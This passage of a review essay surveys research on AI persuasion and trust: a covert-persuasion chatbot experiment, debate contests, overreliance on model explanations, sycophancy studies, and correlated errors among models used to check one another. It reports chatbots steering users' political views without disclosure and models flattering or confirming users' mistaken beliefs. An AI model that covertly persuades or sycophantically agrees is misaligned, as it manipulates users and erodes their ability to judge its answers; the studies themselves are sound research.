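Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot makes political arguments to people who haven't agreed to hear them. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they told some users' chatbots to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other users kept the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

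Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the hidden arguments, which could be chance, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

One reason is that few users heard much of the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it came up, the relevant sentences usually totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Lack of exposure isn't the whole explanation, though, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only about 0.07 standard deviations.

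The comparison was also uneven because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the hidden arguments could be weeks old. To check this, they looked at users who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey. The effect among them was about 0.10, still less than a third of that of the open conversation.

On average, users of the altered chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive, so a company that tried harder to persuade users through its chatbot might lose influence as well as customers.

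Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. A company could train a model to persuade, or slant its answers on many subjects at once, though outsiders would detect that more easily. The experiment is reassuring about hidden persuasion on a subject the user hasn't raised, but less so for an official who asks a model for four pages on sanctions, because the official has chosen the subject and will probably read every line.

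### Good reasons or many reasons?

These results may mean that the models reason well and people respond to good reasons. Some of the evidence supports this reading. Facts persuaded listeners better than stories or moral appeals did, and when GPT-4o had to use accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly any worse at opposing them. We would expect this if true positions have more good evidence behind them and listeners respond to it.

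The other reading is that listeners take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't settle which reading is right. If people are responding to reasons, each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener cares about.

Judged debates give some evidence about the quality of a model's arguments. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters, and it won 51.2 per cent. The raters generally scored it higher than the human debaters on presentation (clarity, confidence and formality) and about the same on substance (convincingness, evidence and originality).

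The restricted models in Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment provide stronger evidence, because they were newer and their opponents included world champions. They tied with the coached debaters when both sides sent messages of about the same length at about the same speed. This suggests that the models argue about as well as some of the best debaters in the world, but they achieved superhuman results only when they could write much more. This favours the second reading, though not decisively. A complicated argument may need more than 55 words, so the restriction could have prevented some better reasoning as well as the extra claims.

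On either reading, winning these contests doesn't show that a model is right. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, and listeners also have to write their replies in that time. Even a careful listener has to take most of the claims on trust, and can't weigh evidence that the model left out.

An experiment could separate the two readings by keeping the number of claims fixed and varying their quality. Specialists could choose twelve true and relevant claims for one group of listeners and twelve weak ones for another, and the same model could present both sets. If the weak claims worked just as well, the persuasion would be mostly due to the number of claims.

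## Why do people trust answers they cannot check?

The listeners in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed false claims, but they had little time to weigh so many. People are also poor at spotting wrong answers even when they have only one to assess and no time limit.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people questions that most of them couldn't have answered alone. Participants saw a model's answer with its explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The models, which are now old, answered between 50 and 63 per cent of the questions correctly.

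The researchers used a statistic called the AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the AUC is the probability that the person was more confident in the right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The participants scored about 0.6.

The models' internal confidence was a much better guide to which answers were doubtful. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can see how strongly it favoured the answer it chose. This measure scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but little of the information it contained reached the people reading the explanations.

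### Longer and more confident

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. Some participants saw answers with no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation, so the added length raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

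One possible reason is that length is a more useful sign of knowledge when a person is speaking. Someone who knows nothing about contract law will struggle to talk about it in detail for five minutes. A language model can explain a wrong answer in detail as easily as a right one.

The participants were, sensibly, less confident when the model wrote that it was not sure. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people were better at judging the model's answers. However, their own answers became no more accurate, since learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you what the right one is.

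How sure a model sounds often doesn't match how accurate it is. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked models in five languages to say how sure they were of their answers. About 15 per cent of the answers that GPT-4o expressed with near-certainty were wrong, ranging from 11 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Mandarin. For two smaller models, the figures were 39 and 49 per cent. The researchers also note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, so a model can win too much trust just by leaving out its doubts.

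### Explaining a wrong answer

Many AI systems now show some of their reasoning, which might help users find mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

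The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full reasoning (the text it produced before answering), a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgements |
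|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Palod and colleagues mainly report false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Arguments on both sides did best on both measures. This format resembles debate, which some researchers have proposed as a way to check AI.

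These figures don't fully support the paper's strongest conclusions. It states that reasoning and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but the answer-only group had the highest false trust. The researchers suggest that those participants knew too little to judge an answer shown alone. The paper also describes two-sided explanations as the only format that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements.

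Explanations made people accept more answers, but most of the increase was in right answers. An argument in favour of an answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged.

Even these differences may be due to chance. Each group made about 200 judgements. If we treat these as independent, two groups' accuracy could easily differ by nearly 10 points by chance, and the largest difference in the table is 6.6. The main text reports no significance tests. The experiment gives some reason to try two-sided explanations, but it doesn't establish that they work.

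Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83 per cent of the time, more often than any other format, and the full reasoning only 57 per cent of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. A confusing explanation may have been a useful sign that something was wrong with the answer.

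### When nobody says "I don't know"

All these participants had to judge an answer, but in ordinary life people can also decide that they don't know enough to have an opinion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI advice affects that decision.

The researchers asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and used a model that nearly always got them wrong. Participants could leave any question unanswered, and those in the AI groups could ask for the model's answer first.

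In one experiment, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent of the time when they could consult it. In another, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, when no money depended on the answers, people got 27.5 per cent of the questions right without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers where people would otherwise have declined.

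Money made people slightly more careful. In the third study, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, and the researchers reminded them of this before every question. People who had the option of using AI declined 8 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent without the payments. They got 16 per cent right and about 76 per cent wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI declined 41 per cent of the time, got 27 per cent right and 32 per cent wrong, and lost about half a cent per question.

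The effect was similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results. In that experiment, when there were no payments, people declined 35 per cent of the time without AI and 1 per cent of the time with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Chatbots answer many questions about films correctly, and the researchers found that stronger models often got most of these right. Relying on the advice may therefore have been a reasonable mistake. Being 76 per cent confident about an obscure detail on the word of an unfamiliar assistant is harder to defend. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know"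 answers as sharply.

### Medical advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer questions that patients had posted on an online medical forum. Four doctors rated the AI answers, and the researchers sorted them into high and low accuracy. In three experiments with about 100 people each, members of the public then read a mixture of AI answers and replies from the forum's doctors.

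People could not tell which answers came from doctors. When they didn't know the source, they judged 95 per cent of the accurate AI answers to be valid, 87 per cent of the inaccurate ones and 81 per cent of the doctors' replies. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI advice as the doctors' advice.

This result may be less alarming than it looks, because the doctors who rated the AI answers knew where they came from. Six other doctors rated AI and human answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas doctors who knew the source marked the AI answers down. Some answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been better than their label, and some of the doctors' hurried forum replies may have been poor. The participants were also only imagining that they were patients. The experiment shows that the public was much worse at telling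 good AI answers from bad ones than the labels suggest it should have been, but it may exaggerate how bad the bad answers were.

People who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones may ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and what kind of care to seek. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Users often left out important details, and when a model mentioned a relevant condition among others, they often failed to pick it out.

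### Evidence within reach

People judge AI answers better when they can look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. Half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict that quoted or summarised the documents, and others saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain.

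The explanations did not significantly increase overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong verdicts. People accepted 36 per cent of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39 per cent when the system explained its verdict and 32 per cent when it explained its uncertainty. They accepted between 71 and 76 per cent of right verdicts, a gap of nearly 40 points, compared with about 21 in the best groups in the study of exam questions. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the documents probably account for much of the wider gap.

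Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim. Those who were given explanations opened fewer documents but did not clearly make more mistakes. The design also encouraged caution, because the alternative to accepting a verdict was to choose to "do more research", and participants never had to do that research.

In another experiment, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using a full document, a few passages that a search tool had picked from it, or a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. With the passages, people worked faster than with the full document and were about as accurate. The explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and made more mistakes, particularly when the answers were long.

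Ordinary chatbot users seldom have such easy access to the evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined real conversations with chatbots, including 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 31.9 per cent of them, the chatbot's answer invoked research, experts, reports or another outside authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when users exported or shared the conversations, so the true gap is probably smaller.

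Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of these exchanges. The other users may have checked elsewhere, but the records wouldn't include that. When a user replies "Are you sure?", the answer comes from the same system that made the original claim.

Warnings are an easier remedy than evidence. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions, found that people who read specific warnings about the risks were generally less comfortable relying on a model than people who saw a generic disclaimer. Explaining how the models work had no significant effect. But lower trust helps only if people become more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones, and a warning that applies to every answer gives them no way to tell the two apart.

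### Why an answer can feel insightful

Readers who call a model's political analysis superhuman usually trust it and also feel that they have understood something. Psychologists have long known that people can have this feeling without having learned anything true. Three of the best-known experiments predate chatbots, so applying them to AI requires some extrapolation.

For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them a text supposedly describing their own character. Every student received the same text, taken largely from an astrology book. It included statements such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which are true of nearly everyone. The students rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average.

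The students were right that the description fitted them, but they mistook this for evidence that the test had revealed something particular to them. They could have discovered the mistake by reading one another's descriptions.

Political analysis can work the same way. Suppose the sanctions memo adds that the government "is more fragile than it appears, but its fall would create problems that its opponents have not prepared for". An official may find this perceptive, and it may well be true, but it would also be true of dozens of other governments, so it can't help the official decide what to do about this one. A reader without expertise can quickly test for this by replacing the country's name with another and seeing whether the sentence still sounds wise.

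A statement can even seem deep without meaning anything. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015), students rated the profundity of sentences that a computer had built from random buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". People who gave higher ratings tended to do worse on tests of reflective thinking. Modern chatbots rarely write such nonsense, but the experiment shows that the right vocabulary and grammar can produce some sense of depth on their own.

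The feeling of discovering one thing can also make people more likely to believe another. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues gave 300 people factual claims in which one word was scrambled, such as "ithlium" for "lithium". Unscrambling a word gives no evidence for a claim, but people who solved the puzzle rated the claim as more likely to be true, even when it was false. The effect was strongest when they reported an "aha" moment.

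The researchers point out that feelings of insight usually accompany correct ideas, as when someone suddenly sees how to solve a puzzle. But the feeling is more reliable when the solver can check that everything fits. An official who has spent weeks on contradictory reports about a foreign army may have the same feeling when a model offers one tidy explanation for all of them, even if another explanation would fit equally well.

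### Agreement that looks like evidence

An answer may also feel like a discovery because it supports what the reader already thought. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence, if that person doesn't realise how the model selected that evidence.

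Participants did a well-known puzzle in which they tried to work out the rule behind a set of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

Suppose someone thinks the narrow rule has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the true rule 40 per cent. The chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. If the narrow rule is right, every example will go up by two. If the true rule is right, suppose that only one random example in 20 would. Someone who believes the example was random should now calculate:

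Probability of the narrow rule = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 97 per cent

After a second example like this, it would be 99.8 per cent. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it matched the person's guess, it would have offered the same example under either rule. The calculation should then be:

Probability of the narrow rule = (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 60 per cent

The example is correct and tells the person nothing. A random example, such as 8-2-14, would have ruled out the narrow rule immediately.

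Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who each made three guesses and saw a new example from the chatbot after each of the first two:

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
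| GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The researchers told the model to praise people's thinking enthusiastically in a fifth group, and 11.8 per cent of that group found the rule. GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour was therefore at least as unhelpful as deliberate flattery or confirmation, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

Even with random examples, about seven in ten people failed to find the rule. But their confidence fell sharply, so most of them at least knew something was wrong. People who used the ordinary chatbot failed more often and became slightly more confident.

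The number puzzle is artificial, and people may hold on to political opinions for other reasons. But an official could easily get the same kind of help. If they ask for evidence that sanctions weaken armies, the model may list five real cases in which an army turned on its government. The official learns little from these without knowing how many armies stayed loyal.

People also seem to like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots, one that tended to endorse what the user had done and one that didn't. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing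 to apologise or make amends.

Nobody knew who was at fault in those conflicts, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have deserved that support. But the researchers also gave 11 models 2,000 stories from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of the stories. In the version of the study that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science*, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

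More flattery doesn't always win more trust. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be agreeable, and one had no special instructions.

In separate tests, the researchers repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with 82 per cent of its answers right, the ordinary version with 60 per cent and the most agreeable version with 9 per cent. Yet the people in the discussions trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one, rating it 3.7 out of 5 compared with 4.3. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying. They rated the more agreeable versions no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already quite agreeable.

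The discussions were about opinions and the factual tests were separate, so these people weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. The instructions may also have made the accurate version sound colder, which could explain some of its lower ratings. A model that disagreed just as often but more warmly might lose less trust.

Obvious flattery can make people trust an AI less. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose as its replies went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell when the replies became openly flattering. Users seem to be somewhat wary of praise they notice, but they may be less wary of an analysis that looks balanced and happens to reach their own conclusion.

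### When trust is deserved

We are right to rely on a bridge engineer's calculations and a pharmacist's knowledge of drug interactions, even though most of us can't check them. Trusting an answer we can't check is reasonable when the source has a good record on that kind of question, or when someone competent has checked its work. An answer's length, confident tone or agreement with the reader is not a good reason to trust it, because wrong answers can have these too.

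When a source is good enough, trusting it can work better than trying to pick out its mistakes. In the study of exam questions, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75 per cent of the right answers and 54 per cent of the wrong ones. Suppose they judged answers from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, and went on accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates:

Correct judgements = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 72 per cent

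If they had accepted every answer, they would have been right 90 per cent of the time. Their suspicion would have led them to reject many more right answers than wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found something similar with much weaker models. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

High trust isn't a mistake in itself, and experiments in which half the answers are wrong can make sensible habits look foolish. Those experiments are still useful for learning what happens when a model is used outside the subjects it is good at, because users may get no warning that this has happened.

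A model can have a good overall record and still be unreliable on questions about causes. Suppose an official asks a model 100 questions, 80 about facts and 20 about causes. If the model gets 98 per cent of the factual questions and 55 per cent of the causal ones right, it will be right about 89 per cent of the time. The official will mostly check the factual answers, because those can be checked, and will find nearly all of them right. But, as with the oil figure in the sanctions memo, those checks are no reason to trust the causal answers.

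## Can a weaker judge recognise a better one?

An official who can't check a model's claims about causes can still try to judge the model itself, as patients judge their doctors. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman states the modern form of the problem in *Experts* (2001). He asks whether a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, and lacks the knowledge to settle the dispute, can have a good reason to trust one of them more.

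Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He was writing about people, and each kind of evidence changes when the expert is a language model.

### Winning the argument

Goldman calls a statement "exoteric" if a novice can check it and "esoteric" if not. In the sanctions memo, the oil figure is exoteric and the sentence about the army is esoteric. Experts' arguments usually depend on esoteric statements, so a novice can rarely judge those arguments directly.

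The novice can still watch how the argument goes. If Anna rebuts every point Ben makes and Ben never answers hers, Anna probably knows more. Goldman treats this as real but inconclusive evidence. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a lawyer can coach a witness to give them.

Levy (2024) thinks, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, that even good rebuttals show only familiarity with the subject and skill in arguing. A well-prepared speaker paid by an oil company will usually debate better than a climate scientist who has never learned how.

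This objection is stronger for language models. A person who can answer every criticism of a position has usually spent years on the subject, but a model can do it within seconds for either side of a dispute. In the quiz experiment, Claude moved people at least as far towards wrong answers as towards right ones. An official can check for this problem by asking the model for a second memo, arguing that sanctions would fail. If it is just as convincing, the quality of the original argument was no reason to believe it.

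### When experts agree

A second opinion is useful only if it is at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and model A accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. If A accepts the claim, the odds that it is true rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If model B accepts it too, the effect depends on how B treats claims that A has accepted:

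| Model B | True claims B also accepts | False claims B also accepts | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently, as well as A | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Shares many of A's mistakes | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Copies A | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. Random choice is a low standard, since a tempting wrong answer would also attract independent human experts. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber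 and colleagues, 2025), using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Choosing a second model from another family may do little to prevent both models from accepting the same false statement. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity as well as from their answers. With one method of reading that activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 per cent within a family to 8.9 per cent across families, and with another method it rose slightly.

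The arithmetic shows why the benefit is small. If two models each accept a share p of false statements, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

Share of false statements both accept = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false statements. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models accept 9.8 per cent of false statements. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2 per cent, while halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 per cent. So consulting better models helps more than consulting more varied ones. In the worst case Gorbett and colleagues report, 37 per cent of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

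Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 often gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question at least 80 per cent of the time, and in 48 per cent of those cases that answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but agreement was a weak sign of correctness for every model tested.

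In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models read maths tutoring conversations and diagnosed what each pupil had misunderstood. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the consensus of human judges. The researchers take this as a sign that the models share errors. That is the likelier explanation, but the scores alone can't rule out that the models understood the pupils better than the judges did.

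Models don't share every mistake. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that, for each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. In a set of open-ended maths problems, there were about 5 per cent that every model tested got wrong. So at least one model often has the right answer, but a reader who sees several answers still has to decide which model to believe.

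### Credentials, interests and track records

Credentials are a kind of agreement too, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider essential. For models, the nearest equivalents are exam results and benchmark scores. We can learn a lot about a person from an exam partly because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who can answer questions about the law can usually apply it. But in the Polish exam, GPT-4.1 did much better on the multiple-choice questions than on the written judgment. Companies also update their models, so a score may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

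Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. An AI developer profits when people like its model's answers, so the model may not be impartial, even though it has no salary or career to protect. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole discipline, because other experts in the field can't reveal it. Models trained on similar text could share a bias in the same way.

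Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess now can later become one that anyone can check. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about eclipses must know something the rest of us don't. The forecasting contests apply this test to models, and they give good grounds for trusting the best systems on similar questions. But novices may never be able to check the memo's sentence about the army, because it is a claim about causes.

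Levy accepts that all these kinds of evidence are relevant but doubts that they can help a novice who has no idea whom to trust. To judge whether scientists agree too readily, for example, the novice would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another, which takes expertise. He thinks people use such evidence mainly to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones. The same seems true of AI. The results of a forecasting contest can help people judge a model if they trust the organisers, but are of little use to them otherwise.

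### Advice as a credence good

Economists study the same problem in markets. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers can't judge even after buying them. A driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine or only a small adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family was.

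They discuss two protections. Verifiability means that the customer can see what the expert did, for instance because the mechanic puts the old part in the boot. Liability means that the expert has to fix the problem. Sources in a sanctions memo work a little like the old part, because they let the official see what the model relied on, but they don't show that it drew the right conclusion. Liability is harder to apply because the official may never know whether the advice worked, unlike a driver, who knows whether the car runs. If the hostile government survives, the model's defenders can say that the allies enforced the embargo badly.

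Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, set up small markets in which experts could cheat customers by giving a cheap treatment for a serious problem or by charging too much. When experts faced no liability, people were less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one. This suggests that people can be wary of AI when the rules make clear that the expert can profit by cheating them. Their wariness was justified, because the AI experts earned more than the human experts did, at the customers' expense.

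One advantage of AI was that its instructions could be written down and shown to customers. When human experts could choose an AI system's objective and customers could see the choice, experts who told their AI to consider everyone's benefit won business from selfish experts. These markets worked better than markets with only human experts, but the improvement disappeared when the objectives were hidden. A chatbot user would also have to trust that the published instructions were the real ones and that the model followed them.

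### Why politics has no chess match

Once chess engines surpassed grandmasters, grandmasters could no longer measure the engines' skill by rating their moves. Manheim points out that playing against an engine doesn't solve this, because a grandmaster who loses every game can't tell whether the engine is slightly or vastly better. Games between engines showed that engines did not pull far ahead of the best people until about 2007, ten years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

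A weak chess player can tell which of two engines is stronger because the rules decide who has won, whatever anyone thinks of the moves, and the engines can play thousands of games from the same starting position. Two political advisers can't each govern the same country through the same year. Elections and lawsuits have winners, but voters and judges choose them, and the side with worse advice may win because it had the better candidate or the stronger case. A debate is easy to repeat, but it measures persuasion. Financial markets come closest to chess, since a profit doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning behind it. But luck can hide skill for years, and a profit shows only that the trader was right about prices.

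Rejecting advice can also prevent people from finding out whether it was right. In Manheim's medical example, a model recommends a treatment that would work better than the doctors' own. The doctors believe it is unsafe and refuse to use it, so nobody finds out that it was better. Similarly, a government that rejects a strange but correct policy doesn't find out that it was correct.

A weaker judge can sometimes learn to understand a better player. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Manheim says that people can mostly follow superhuman chess because it is still chess. He also suggests that players of the board game Go may have come to understand move 37, a famously unexpected move by the program AlphaGo, by revising their ideas about the game. But AlphaGo had won, so they knew the move was worth studying. Political analysts have no such result to help them decide which strange ideas are worth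 the effort.

### A hundred surprising claims

A reader without such a result can fail to notice even a large improvement. Suppose a model makes 100 surprising claims about politics, of which 20 are true. If a reader accepts 70 per cent of the true claims and 50 per cent of the false ones, about as people did in the study of exam questions, that makes 14 true claims and 40 false ones, 54 in total.

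A much better model then makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true. The reader accepts 42 true claims and 20 false ones, or 62 in total. The number of true claims has tripled, but the reader accepts only eight more claims overall. That difference could easily arise by chance between two sets of 100 claims.

| True claims out of 100 | Claims accepted | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
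| 20 | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| 60 | 62 | 20 | 18 |
| 90 | 68 | 5 | 27 |

The reader can err by accepting plausible false claims or by rejecting true ones that seem strange. With the weak model, most of the reader's errors are of the first kind. As the model improves, plausible false claims become rarer and the reader rejects more true ones. With the best model in the table, the reader would do far better to accept everything, but has no way of knowing that.

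The example assumes that the reader stays equally good at judging claims. A more capable model might make true claims that are harder to believe. If the reader accepted only half of the 60 true claims, the total would be 50, less than the weak model's, and the reader would conclude that the more capable model was worse.

Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. Each judge marked other models' answers against its own, so it accepted mistakes it shared with weaker models and rejected stronger models' right answers to questions it had got wrong. If such a judge gets 70 questions out of 100 right, it will give a perfect model a score of 70 and a copy of itself 100.

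Human judges can make the same mistake when they write an answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports a test of more than 12,000 questions in which 37 models all gave the same "wrong" answer to one question, and 36 of them did so on six more. The researchers attributed this agreement to flaws in the test, which they could discover because someone could look up the answers again.

### Could anything prove the claim wrong?

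Some researchers object to the claim of superhuman reasoning itself. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, applies the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. He argues that many reports of machines reasoning their way to new science fail this test, for four reasons:

- Outsiders can't search the training data, so they can't tell whether a finding is new or something the model had read.
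- Companies keep changing their models, so nobody can repeat the experiment.
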